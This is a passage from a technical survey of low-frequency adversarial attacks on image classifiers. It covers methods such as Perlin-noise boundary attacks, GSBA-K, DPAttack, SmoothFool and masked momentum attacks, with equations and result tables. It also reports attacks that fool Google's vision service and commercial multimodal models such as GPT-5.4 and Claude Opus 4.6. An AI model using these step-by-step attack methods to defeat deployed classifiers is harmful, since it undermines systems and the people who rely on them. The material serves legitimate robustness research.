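
### Perlin noise in the boundary attack

Brunner and colleagues changed the boundary attack in a similar way at about the same time, but used Perlin noise instead of a cosine transform. For each step, they shuffle the list of 256 numbers that determines the pattern and use the resulting smooth texture as the noise. This concentrates the search at low frequencies without setting a sharp cut-off. They expected the patterns to be very similar to those from the cosine transform.

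They tested the change in targeted attacks on Inception v3, a convolutional network, using 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Each attack started from a photograph of the target class and succeeded if it reduced the Euclidean distance from the original photograph to below 25.89, a root-mean-square change of about 13 grey levels. They also tested two other improvements. A *mask* concentrates the noise where the current image differs most from the original photograph, and a *surrogate gradient* biases the noise towards a direction computed on another model.

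| Changes to the boundary attack | Success within 5,000 queries | Within 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 57% |
| Mask | 22% | 44% |
| Surrogate gradient | 19% | 38% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

Of the three, Perlin noise had the largest effect when used alone. Everything else in the attack stayed the same, so this result is better evidence for smooth noise than Guo and colleagues' comparison of boundary attacks. It still doesn't show whether structured patterns of higher frequency would help as much.

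Adding the mask to Perlin noise raised success from 57% to 80%, nearly as large a gain as Perlin noise brought on its own. The attacker benefits from knowing where to change the image as well as which frequencies to use.

Brunner and colleagues also attacked Google's service with a street photograph. After 1,000 queries, the service no longer returned "pedestrian" or related labels such as "person" and "walking". They again describe the change to the photograph as small enough to fool an unsuspecting observer.

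### GSBA-K: low frequencies as a standard component

By 2025, researchers were using low-frequency sampling as part of more complicated attacks. GSBA-K, by Reza and colleagues, uses the model's scores to change the model's top $K$ labels instead of only the first. It estimates a gradient from low-frequency noise and follows it until the labels change, then uses binary search to find the boundary where they change back. From there, it repeatedly estimates the direction of the boundary and searches along a semicircle for a point closer to the original image.

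The noise comes from the subspace at $r=1/4$, which has 1/16 of the dimensions. The first estimate uses 30 queries, and later ones use gradually more. These numbers are small enough for the condition derived above to apply.

Reza and colleagues compared it with Square Attack, a strong score-based method that adds small square blocks of noise at random positions. On ResNet-50, with only the top label to change, the success rates were:

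| Goal and largest Euclidean norm | Queries | Square Attack | GSBA-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, norm 2 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Untargeted, norm 2 | 5,000 | 75.8% | 85.3% |
| Untargeted, norm 2 | 30,000 | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Targeted, norm 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| Targeted, norm 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

A norm of 2, or about 1.3 grey levels, is about a sixth of what Guo and colleagues accepted for their boundary attack in 2018, so query attacks have become much more precise. This comparison doesn't show how much low frequencies contribute, because the two methods differ in almost every respect.

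An ablation gives better evidence because it changes one component and leaves the rest alone. Reza and colleagues varied the frequency ratio on 100 photographs in a harder task, where the attack had to replace the model's top two labels with two chosen ones. They counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's norm was at most 20.

| $r$ | Share of dimensions | Median norm after 4,000 queries | Median norm after 8,000 | Success after 4,000 |
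|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.82 | 10.30 | 47% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 12.55 | 8.47 | 59% |
| 1/3 | 1/9 | 11.74 | 7.05 | 64% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 9.29 | 5.72 | 72% |
| 1/6 | 1/36 | 11.72 | 6.40 | 66% |
| 1/8 | 1/64 | 10.22 | 6.92 | 68% |

Every restricted search beat the unrestricted one at both budgets. At $r=1/4$, the median perturbation was a little over half as large as with the unrestricted search. The best ratio is less certain, because the sample is small and the ranking of 1/6 and 1/8 reverses between the two budgets.

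The ablation changes both the size of the subspace and its frequencies, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of frequency. Size alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the calculation above predicts no gain from an arbitrary smaller subspace. The results suggest that low frequencies contain a disproportionate share of the gradient, but another band might too.

### A starting point taken from the photograph's own frequencies

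*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) uses frequency information at the start of an attack that receives only the model's top label. The attack, DPAttack, moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, so it searches for a pattern of increases and decreases that changes the label while keeping that amount as small as possible.

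Earlier attacks of this type, RayS and ADBA, start with all pluses, which brightens the whole image. They then flip the signs in large sections of the image, then in smaller ones, and keep the flips that help. DPAttack starts with a pattern based on the photograph:

1. Divide the photograph into blocks and apply the cosine transform to each.
2. For each frequency, measure how much its weight varies between blocks.
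3. Draw random weights with the same variances and apply the inverse transform.
4. Keep only the sign of each resulting value.

These steps need no queries. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the starting pattern is mostly low-frequency, although the signs and the edges between blocks add high frequencies. DPAttack then flips whole runs of equal signs, which preserves the pattern's structure. The full version also uses a few queries to choose the block size and compares the starting pattern with one made of coloured squares.

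On ResNet-50, with a maximum-norm bound of 0.05, the gain was largest for small budgets:

| Query budget | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

With the largest budget, successful attacks took a median of 102 queries for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. On a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the success rate after 50 queries was 7.5% for ADBA and 39.5% for DPAttack. At the same bound, DPAttack fooled Google's service on every test image and ADBA on 53% of them.

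DPAttack needed a median of 39 queries, far fewer than the 1,128 that Guo and colleagues reported in 2018, but it was allowed larger changes. Moving every value by 0.05 gives a root-mean-square change of about 13 grey levels, compared with 8 under the older criterion.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on frequency in an ablation that combined several starting patterns with either ADBA's search or their own. They allowed 500 queries and tested ViT and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, a wide convolutional network.

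| Starting pattern | ViT, ADBA's search | ViT, new search | WideResNet-50, ADBA's search | WideResNet-50, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All pluses | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Photograph's frequencies | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

The photograph's frequencies beat random pixel noise in every column. But with ADBA's search, they only matched all pluses on ViT and did much worse than all pluses on the adversarially trained model. They beat all pluses only with the new search, and on the adversarially trained model the difference was 2 percentage points, or 4 of about 200 images.

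A starting pattern of all pluses is a flat wave, the lowest-frequency pattern possible. The ablation therefore supports structured starting patterns over pixel noise, but it doesn't show that lower frequencies are always better. It also can't isolate the effect of frequency, because the new search takes its groups of pixels from the starting pattern, so changing the pattern also changes how the search proceeds.

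It is also uncertain why the pattern works. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in photographs. On ViT, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and 0.88 and 0.93 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50, both colour correlations were above 0.9, but the brightness correlation was only 0.03. This exception is significant because all the models were more sensitive to brightness than to either colour channel.

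### Searching an autoencoder's latent space

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents a rival approach that replaces the cosine transform with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. The attacker searches the space of these numbers, called the latent space, using only the winning label and a semicircular search similar to the one in GSBA-K.

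Reconstruction loses fine texture, so submitting the reconstructed image would make it look blurry. Khine and colleagues avoid this by adding only the difference between two reconstructions to the original photograph $x$:

$$x'=x+G(z)-G(z_0).$$

Here $G$ is the network that reconstructs images, $z_0$ is the compressed photograph and $z$ is the altered version. If $z=z_0$, the photograph is unchanged.

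Khine and colleagues report that their targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 are six times smaller than those of the best earlier methods. After 5,000 queries, their images score above 0.99 on SSIM, which measures structural similarity and gives 1 for identical images. They score below 0.01 on LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal features and gives 0 for identical ones. Both scores are computed rather than judged by viewers.

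The autoencoder and the low-frequency subspace both give the attacker fewer directions to search and make a larger share of them useful. The cosine transform needs no training, while an autoencoder must be trained on a large collection of images. However, one trained on ImageNet could still be used to attack photographs of places and faces from other collections.

The sixfold reduction comes from comparing complete attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Differences between reconstructions may well be mostly low-frequency, since the autoencoder discards fine texture, but the autoencoder can also learn shapes and textures that no frequency cut-off would select. Comparing the autoencoder with a cosine subspace of the same dimension, using the same search, would show how much that learning contributes to the reduction.

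## Searching low frequencies with gradients

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient exactly, so they don't need queries to find useful directions. But the gradient contains waves of every frequency, and following it usually produces fine noise. To get a smooth perturbation, the attacker has to filter at some step. Transfer attacks use the same methods.

### Projected gradient descent and momentum

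Projected gradient descent alternates between a step that raises the loss and a correction that restores the norm bound. With a maximum-norm bound, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta_t$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every value of the perturbation to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. A single step with $\alpha=\epsilon$ is the older fast gradient sign method.

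The step uses the sign of the gradient because the norm limits each value separately. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$ and the loss is roughly linear, the best step moves every value by the full $\alpha$, up or down according to its gradient. Under a Euclidean bound, the best step is $\alpha g_t/\|g_t\|_2$, and the correction shrinks every value of the perturbation by the same factor.

The loss has many local peaks, so an attack could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses were very similar and conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. A low-frequency attack can also start from random points, but it has to draw them from the low-frequency subspace, or the perturbation will contain pixel noise before the first step.

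Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running sum of past ones:

$$p_{t+1}=\mu\,p_t+\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1},\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(p_{t+1}).$$

$\mu$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Dividing by $\|g_t\|_1$, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. Taking $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$ keeps the perturbation within the bound.

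Momentum steadies the direction of the search, which helps most when a perturbation computed on one model is used against another. Perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images without momentum and 48.8% with it, while both versions fooled Inception v3 every time. The method won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, and Sharma and colleagues built their low-frequency attack on it. The perturbation stays smooth when momentum is added, because a sum of low-frequency patterns is also low-frequency.

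### Dropping the gradient's high frequencies

The low-frequency Carlini–Wagner attack keeps only the low-frequency cosine weights of the pixel gradient. Guo and colleagues use the chain rule to show that this is the same as optimising those weights directly.

Let the columns of a matrix $B$ be the low-frequency cosine waves, and let $v$ be the list of their weights. The perturbation is $\delta=Bv$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the weights:

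$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v}=B^{\mathsf T}g.$$

Multiplying by $B^{\mathsf T}$ computes the cosine transform and keeps only the low-frequency weights. A step of size $\alpha$ on the weights therefore changes the pixels by

$$B\,(\alpha B^{\mathsf T}g)=\alpha\,BB^{\mathsf T}g=\alpha Pg,$$

where $P=BB^{\mathsf T}$ is the low-pass filter. The attacker can store weights or pixels and will get the same perturbation.

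This holds for plain gradient steps but not for every optimiser. Adam, which the Carlini–Wagner attack uses, rescales each variable by its own factor. When the variables are pixels, unequal factors turn a smooth gradient into an uneven step. Optimising the cosine weights is safer because the perturbation stays low-frequency whatever the factors are.

### Optimising through a frequency mask

Sharma and colleagues leave the perturbation unrestricted but filter it before the model sees it. They multiply its cosine weights by a mask of zeros and ones, transform back and add the result to the photograph. With a low-pass mask, the chain rule gives

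$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal L(x+P\delta,\,y)=P\,\nabla\mathcal L\big|_{x+P\delta},$$

so the gradient passes through the same filter as before. The stored $\delta$ may pick up high frequencies from the sign step, but they never reach the model, and a final use of the mask removes them.

A mask can also select any other set of frequencies, which lets an experimenter separate the effect of low frequencies from the effect of a smaller search space. Sharma and colleagues built four masks that keep about the same number of weights. For 128 by 128 weights on a 299-pixel image, the formulas give these sets:

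- The low mask keeps the lowest 128 by 128 weights.
- The middle mask keeps those outside the lowest 191 by 191 but inside the lowest 230 by 230.
- The high mask keeps everything outside the lowest 270 by 270.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns.

The low mask beat the other three in their tests, so the size of the search space cannot explain its advantage.

### Blurring, fading and penalising

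A blur also removes high frequencies, but its effect strengthens gradually as frequency rises. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by about $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$, so it halves the amplitude at $0.187/\sigma$ cycles per pixel. For a width of 2 pixels, this halfway point is 21 cycles per image in a 224-pixel photograph and 3 in a 32-pixel one.

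Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, arrived at a blur for a different reason. They wanted a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by up to 10 pixels, in the hope that it would depend less on the surrogate. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. They assumed instead that a small shift barely changes the gradient, in which case averaging over the copies amounts to averaging shifted versions of one gradient. That average is a blur:

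$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(W*g_t),$$

where $W$ holds the weight of each shift and $*$ means convolution, the operation that replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

Recent attacks on commercial vision-language models still filter gradients. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each cosine weight of the gradient by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ rises from 0 for the flat wave to 1 for the fastest diagonal one. With the paper's preferred $p$ of 1.5, a horizontal wave of 14 cycles per 224-pixel image keeps 87% of its weight, and the fastest horizontal wave keeps 16%. Reducing the weights gradually worked better than a sharp cut-off.

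An attack counted as successful if a second model judged the victim model's descriptions of the altered image and a chosen target image to be similar. Adding the filter to the attack raised success from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. The filter therefore helps on some models, but the choice of attack it is added to affects success much more.

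An attacker can also add a roughness penalty to the loss instead of modifying the gradient directly. Smoothness is then one of several goals, so the result depends on the penalty's weight. Dabouei and colleagues tested such an attack as a baseline for SmoothFool.

### Signs and clipping put high frequencies back

Filtering the gradient does not guarantee a low-frequency perturbation, because later steps can add high frequencies back. For example, suppose that the row of four pixels from the first section, $(8,\,2,\,4,\,-6)$, is now a gradient, and that the low-pass filter keeps the waves $j=0$ and $j=1$.

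| Operations | Resulting row | Share of squared size in the two deleted waves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 2, 4, −6 | 25% |
| Filter | 7.62, 4.33, −0.33, −3.62 | 0% |
| Filter, then sign | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 15% |
| Sign, then filter | 1.35, 0.85, 0.15, −0.35 | 0% |
| Filter, then clip to ±4 | 4, 4, −0.33, −3.62 | 7% |
| Filter, then rescale to a maximum of 4 | 4, 2.27, −0.17, −1.90 | 0% |

Taking the sign adds high frequencies because it turns gentle slopes into sudden jumps. This happens to longer waves too. The sign of a pure cosine wave is a square wave, which has about 19% of its squared size at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. The attacks by Dong, Pang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues both take the sign after filtering, so their perturbations are smoother than ordinary ones but not confined to low frequencies.

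Filtering after taking the sign fixes this but can break the norm bound, as with the value of 1.35. The attacker then has to clip or rescale the perturbation, as in the last two rows of the table. In this example, the rescaled perturbation has only 55% of the squared size of the clipped one. Wani and colleagues take the sign, filter and then clip, so the perturbations in their test were only approximately low-frequency.

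The conflict comes from limiting individual pixels while also restricting which frequencies the perturbation can contain. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, make this criticism of frequency attacks in general and propose a norm built from the transform. A Euclidean bound largely avoids the problem, since the step and the correction each multiply the whole pattern by a single number. The valid pixel range is still a problem under any norm. Where the photograph is nearly white, a smooth brightening reaches the upper limit, and clipping cuts it off along the edges of the bright object.

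### SmoothFool

SmoothFool, by Dabouei and colleagues, looks for a small perturbation with a chosen degree of smoothness and deals with clipping explicitly. It defines roughness as the squared size of whatever a blur removes:

$$\Omega(\delta;h)=\|\delta-\delta*h\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is a blur kernel. A flat perturbation has almost no roughness, and pixel noise has a lot. Dividing by $\|\delta\|_2^2$ gives the share of the perturbation that is rough, whatever its overall size.

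The ideal attack would minimise a weighted sum of size and roughness while changing the label and keeping every pixel valid. This is hard to solve directly, so SmoothFool approximates the decision boundary, where the correct label and a wrong one have equal scores, with a flat surface. Each round has five steps:

1. Run DeepFool, an earlier attack that finds a nearly minimal perturbation, to get a point $x_p$ just across the nearest boundary.
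2. Compute the boundary's normal $\nu=\nabla f_{\text{wrong}}(x_p)-\nabla f_{\text{correct}}(x_p)$, the direction in which the wrong label's score gains fastest on the correct one's.
3. Blur it with a Gaussian kernel $G$ of width $\sigma$ to get $\tilde\nu=G*\nu$.
4. Move the image along $\tilde\nu$ just far enough to reach the flat approximation of the boundary.
5. Bring any invalid pixels back into range with a smooth form of clipping.

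The real boundary is curved, so the image may still have its original label after one round. SmoothFool repeats the process from the new position until the label changes.

### Why a smoother direction needs a larger step

The flat boundary contains the points $z$ with $\nu\cdot(z-x_p)=0$. Substituting $z=x+\rho\tilde\nu$ gives the scaling that reaches it:

$$\rho=\frac{\nu\cdot(x_p-x)}{\nu\cdot\tilde\nu}.$$

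The shortest distance from the image to this surface is $D=\nu\cdot(x_p-x)/\|\nu\|_2$. The smooth perturbation $\rho\tilde\nu$ therefore has size

$$\|\rho\tilde\nu\|_2=D\,\frac{\|\nu\|_2\,\|\tilde\nu\|_2}{\nu\cdot\tilde\nu}=\frac{D}{\cos\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the original normal and the blurred one. The more the blur removes, the larger the angle and the longer the step. If $\theta$ reached 90 degrees, no step along $\tilde\nu$ would get any closer to the boundary.

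With a sharp low-pass filter, $\cos\theta=\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of the normal's squared length that lies at low frequencies. For the four-pixel row, $s=0.75$, so the smooth step would be $1/\sqrt{0.75}\approx1.15$ times as long as the shortest one.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) calls low-frequency attacks on CLIP inherently inefficient, because the model's gradients are biased towards high frequencies and conflict with any low-frequency constraint. In the formula, this means $\cos\theta$ is small, so the attack needs a larger perturbation but is still possible. How much larger depends on the model. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found only a modest increase at $r=1/8$.

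### Smooth clipping

Large steps often push pixels out of the valid range. SmoothFool spreads the correction over the surrounding pixels instead of truncating each one separately. It marks the pixels above 1 and those below 0, blurs both sets of marks with the kernel $G$ to get smooth masks $m_1$ and $m_0$, and updates the perturbation:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta\,\max(x+\delta-1)\,m_1-\eta\,\min(x+\delta)\,m_0.$$

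Here $\eta$ is a step size. The maximum and minimum are over the whole image, so they give the largest overshoot at each end of the range. The second term lowers the perturbation around pixels that are too bright, and the third raises it around those that are too dark. SmoothFool repeats the update until every pixel is valid.

The attack blurs every correction, so the perturbation stays smooth. The blurring also weakens the change to nearby pixels that were already valid, and the attack may need another round to reach the boundary.

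### The size and success of SmoothFool's perturbations

With a blur width of 2, SmoothFool fooled the classifier on more than 99.9% of images in each of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This rate counts only images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. The attack doesn't limit the norm of its perturbations, so their size is more informative than the success rate.

| Dataset and network | Average norm, DeepFool | Average norm, SmoothFool | Ratio |
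|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.23 | 2.32 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-F | 0.19 | 1.60 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.1 |

Dabouei and colleagues write that their perturbations are only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's. That is about right for ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the ratio is roughly eight. The difference is unsurprising, because a blur of width 2 removes far more of the frequency range of a 32-pixel image than of an ImageNet image, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are especially sensitive to the high frequencies it removes. If we ignore the curvature of the boundary, these ratios correspond to a $\cos\theta$ of about 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

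If the norms are on the 0-to-1 scale, the ImageNet perturbations have a root-mean-square size of less than half a grey level. Saving the image in an ordinary file could erase much of the perturbation, because it rounds every value to a whole level.

SmoothFool's perturbations were much smoother than DeepFool's. On ImageNet, a blur of width 1 would remove 66% to 87% of the squared size of DeepFool's perturbations but only 4% to 5% of SmoothFool's. The attack with a roughness penalty produced perturbations that were rougher than SmoothFool's (the blur would remove 29% to 39%) and larger (norms of 3.5 to 5.1), yet it fooled the ImageNet networks on only 58% to 66% of images. It used one penalty weight for each dataset, chosen to make the perturbations as smooth as possible, so tuning the weight for each image might narrow the gap.

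SmoothFool succeeds less often as the blur gets wider. The table gives the widest blur at which it still reached each success rate on the most resistant network tested.

| Dataset | 100% success | 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 124.4 |
| ImageNet | 19.3 | 165.3 |

A blur of width 19.3 halves the amplitude of waves with about 2 cycles across a 224-pixel image, so very smooth perturbations can fool ImageNet classifiers if their size is unrestricted. The norms of the perturbations grow with the blur width, as the formula predicts.

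Extremely smooth perturbations work much better on some classes than on others. At a width of 100 on CIFAR-10, SmoothFool fooled VGG-F on 52.1% of birds but 6.5% of cars. It fooled ResNet-18 most often on dogs (52.7%) and, as with VGG-F, least often on cars (2.2%). At that width the perturbation is almost a uniform tint, so these differences may reflect how much the networks rely on colour to recognise each class.

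### SmoothFool against defences on CIFAR-10

Dabouei and colleagues also computed perturbations on an undefended ResNet-18, without using any knowledge of the defence, and tested them on defended versions. They compared SmoothFool with DeepFool, repeated gradient-sign steps and the random colour-shift attack that they criticise.

| Defence | SmoothFool, width 1 | SmoothFool, width 3 | SmoothFool, width 5 | DeepFool | Sign steps | Colour shift |
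|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on single sign steps | 58.6% | 70.7% | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.6% | 64.5% |
| Training on projected gradient descent | 57.2% | 67.3% | 72.8% | 12.3% | 21.0% | 61.4% |
| Training on several models' adversarial examples | 54.5% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 14.0% | 18.7% | 62.2% |
| Training on SmoothFool, width 1 | 11.5% | 42.9% | 53.4% | 37.2% | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Trained noise remover | 43.7% | 57.2% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 9.3% | 46.9% |
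| MagNet | 46.4% | 65.5% | 52.6% | 8.9% | 10.7% | 25.1% |

SmoothFool did far better than DeepFool against almost every defence, but smoothness is only part of the reason. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the undefended model's decision boundary, so a slight change to the model often restores the correct label. SmoothFool's perturbations are several times as large on this dataset. The random colour shifts, which use no gradient, also fooled the three conventionally trained defences on more than 60% of images. When Sharma and colleagues fixed the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less successful.

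Training on SmoothFool's own perturbations gives clearer evidence that frequency matters, because it protected the network poorly against frequencies outside the range used in training. It cut SmoothFool's success rate to 11.5% at the width used in training, but smoother perturbations still worked about half the time. The trained network was also the most vulnerable of the six to DeepFool.

MagNet uses autoencoders to move an image back towards the natural images they were trained on. SmoothFool got past this defence more often at width 3 than at width 5, which Dabouei and colleagues attribute to the smoother perturbations being larger.

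When all perturbations were scaled to a maximum change of 16 grey levels, those computed on VGG-16 fooled another ImageNet model, ResNet-101, on 12.6% of images without smoothing and 20.7% with a blur of width 10. Triangular and flat blur kernels brought similar gains, so the exact shape of the filter matters little. The smoothed perturbations may still be larger overall, because a smooth pattern can stay near its maximum over a wide area, while an unsmoothed DeepFool perturbation may peak at a few pixels.

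SmoothFool can also produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. With a limit of 10 grey levels, smoothing raised the success of a pattern made for VGG-16 from 78.3% to 84.5% on that network. On ResNet-101, success rose from 64.8% to 69.9% at a smoothing width of 5, then slipped to 68.7% at a width of 10. A smoother pattern needs to be larger, so under a fixed limit more smoothing eventually stops helping.

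### Smoothness that follows the image's edges

"Smooth" can also mean something quite different from low-frequency. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, want a perturbation that varies slowly where the photograph does but may jump at its edges and look noisy in its textured areas. They treat the pixels as points in a network and give each pair of neighbours a weight $w_{ij}$, which is large when their colours are similar. Given an unrestricted pattern $z$, their filter finds the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

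$$\frac{a}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\|\hat\delta_i-\hat\delta_j\|^2+(1-a)\,\|\delta-z\|^2.$$

Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ divided by the square root of that pixel's total weight. The first term penalizes different changes to similar neighbouring pixels, the second keeps the result close to $z$, and $a$ sets the balance between them. The ImageNet experiments use $a=0.997$, which smooths strongly.

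If a row of pixels in a photograph is 200, 200, 50, 50, the weight between the second and third pixels is close to zero, so the perturbation $(6,\,6,\,-6,\,-6)$ counts as almost perfectly smooth. Yet it has the same shape as the sign row in the earlier table, with 15% of its squared size in the waves that the low-pass filter deletes. The weights depend on the photograph's content, whereas low-frequency attacks use the same waves for every photograph. A filter with these weights can therefore hide changes in texture and along edges, which a low-frequency perturbation cannot do.

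The filter is linear, so the chain rule works much as it did for cosine weights. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues optimise $z$ with a Carlini–Wagner attack, which filters the pattern before it reaches the model and passes the gradient back through the same filter. They also tried a simpler version that smooths the gradient inside projected gradient descent.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Success rate | Average norm |
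|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 4.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 1.80 |
| Projected gradient descent, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 |

The smoothed Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller perturbations than the ordinary one, which Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues call surprising. Restricting the search to smooth perturbations cannot lower the minimum size needed, so the ordinary attack's perturbations must have been well above that minimum. Projected gradient descent did find smaller perturbations than the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. Smoothing it, as expected, raised the average norm by about a sixth and made the attack fail slightly more often.

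## Success against defended and unseen models

Restricting a white-box attack to low frequencies normally makes the perturbation larger, so an attacker needs another reason to do it. In 2019, Yash Sharma and colleagues looked for one in attacks on defended models and on models the attacker can't access. Sharma and two others had won a 2018 attack competition by blurring the gradient at each step, which hinted that smoothing helps. But a blur removes high frequencies and also leaves fewer directions to search. Either effect could explain the win, and the 2019 experiment separates them.

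### Four masks with the same number of weights

Sharma and colleagues ran the momentum attack of Dong, Liao and colleagues on 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition, each 299 by 299 pixels. They ran it without a mask and with low, middle, high and random frequency masks. Each mask kept about $n^2$ cosine weights per colour channel, with $n$ set to 256, 128, 64 or 32.

To keep the number of weights equal across masks, Sharma and colleagues make the high mask by deleting a low-frequency square with sides of $\sqrt{d^2-n^2}$, where $d$ is the image's width, which leaves $n^2$ of the $d^2$ weights. The middle mask deletes equal numbers of weights below and above its band. For the random mask, they average results over three draws.

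| $n$ | Share of weights kept | Low mask stops at, in cycles per image | High mask starts at, in cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 73% | 127.5 | 77 |
| 128 | 18% | 63.5 | 135 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 31.5 | 146 |
| 32 | 1.1% | 15.5 | 149 |

The limits apply to each axis separately, and a wave passes the high mask if its frequency is high enough along either axis. At $n=256$ the low and high masks overlap heavily, so smaller values of $n$ give a much clearer test. The smallest low mask is close to the subspace at $r=1/8$.

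If attacks improved only because they had fewer directions to search, all four masks should help about equally. If only the low mask helps, the cause must be the frequencies it keeps.

Untargeted attacks could change each value by up to 16 grey levels and took one step or ten. Targeted attacks could change each value by up to 32 levels and took ten steps. The main defended target was an Inception-ResNet-v2 network with *ensemble adversarial training*, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed on other, already trained models as well as on the network itself. Sharma and colleagues attacked it alone and behind each of the four leading preprocessing defences from the 2017 competition. The undefended target was NASNet-Large, one of the best ImageNet classifiers of the time.

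They tested three levels of access. In the white-box tests, they computed each perturbation on the target itself. In the "grey-box" tests, they computed it on the adversarially trained network and then tried it on that network with a preprocessing step in front. In the transfer tests, they used four sources: one undefended network, three undefended networks together, one adversarially trained network, and three adversarially trained networks together. With five defended targets, this made 20 pairs of source and target.

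### Where the low mask helped

The low mask beat the other three throughout. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, gave the same pattern of results as the low mask. The comparison with the unrestricted attack was more mixed:

| Test | Low mask compared with no restriction |
|---|---|
| White-box, adversarially trained, untargeted, one step | Better |
| White-box, adversarially trained, untargeted, ten steps | About the same |
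| White-box, adversarially trained, targeted | Better |
| Grey-box, preprocessing added, all settings | Much better |
| Transfer to defended models, untargeted | Much better |
| Transfer to defended models, targeted | No useful gain, both fail |
| White-box, undefended | Worse |
| Transfer between undefended models | No gain |

The unrestricted ten-step untargeted attack already succeeded consistently against the adversarially trained model, so restricting it to low frequencies could only hinder it. The restriction helped when the attack had fewer steps or a harder goal.

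The one-step result is notable because the low-frequency perturbation was no larger in Euclidean norm than the unrestricted one. An unrestricted sign step changes every value by the full 16 levels, and the low-frequency mask removes part of that pattern. But filtering can push individual values above the 16-level limit, and the paper doesn't mention a final clip.

The low-frequency attack did about equally well on the adversarially trained network and on NASNet, while the unrestricted attack did much better on NASNet. The defence had weakened the unrestricted attack but left the low-frequency one largely unaffected. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two networks also have different architectures.

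Sharma and colleagues also ran transfer tests. For each source model, they measured the relative difference between the success rate on a defended target and the rate on NASNet, which was undefended. The difference was consistently smaller for low-frequency perturbations, and it almost disappeared when the source was adversarially trained. They conclude that the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

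Preprocessing the images added almost no protection against low-frequency attacks. The winning 2017 defence, a trained noise remover, didn't lower the low-frequency attack's success rate at all, even when the attack had to make the model output one chosen label out of 1,000. This is stronger evidence than the JPEG tests by Guo and colleagues, because the low-frequency attack in those tests also used a different step size from the attack it was compared with.

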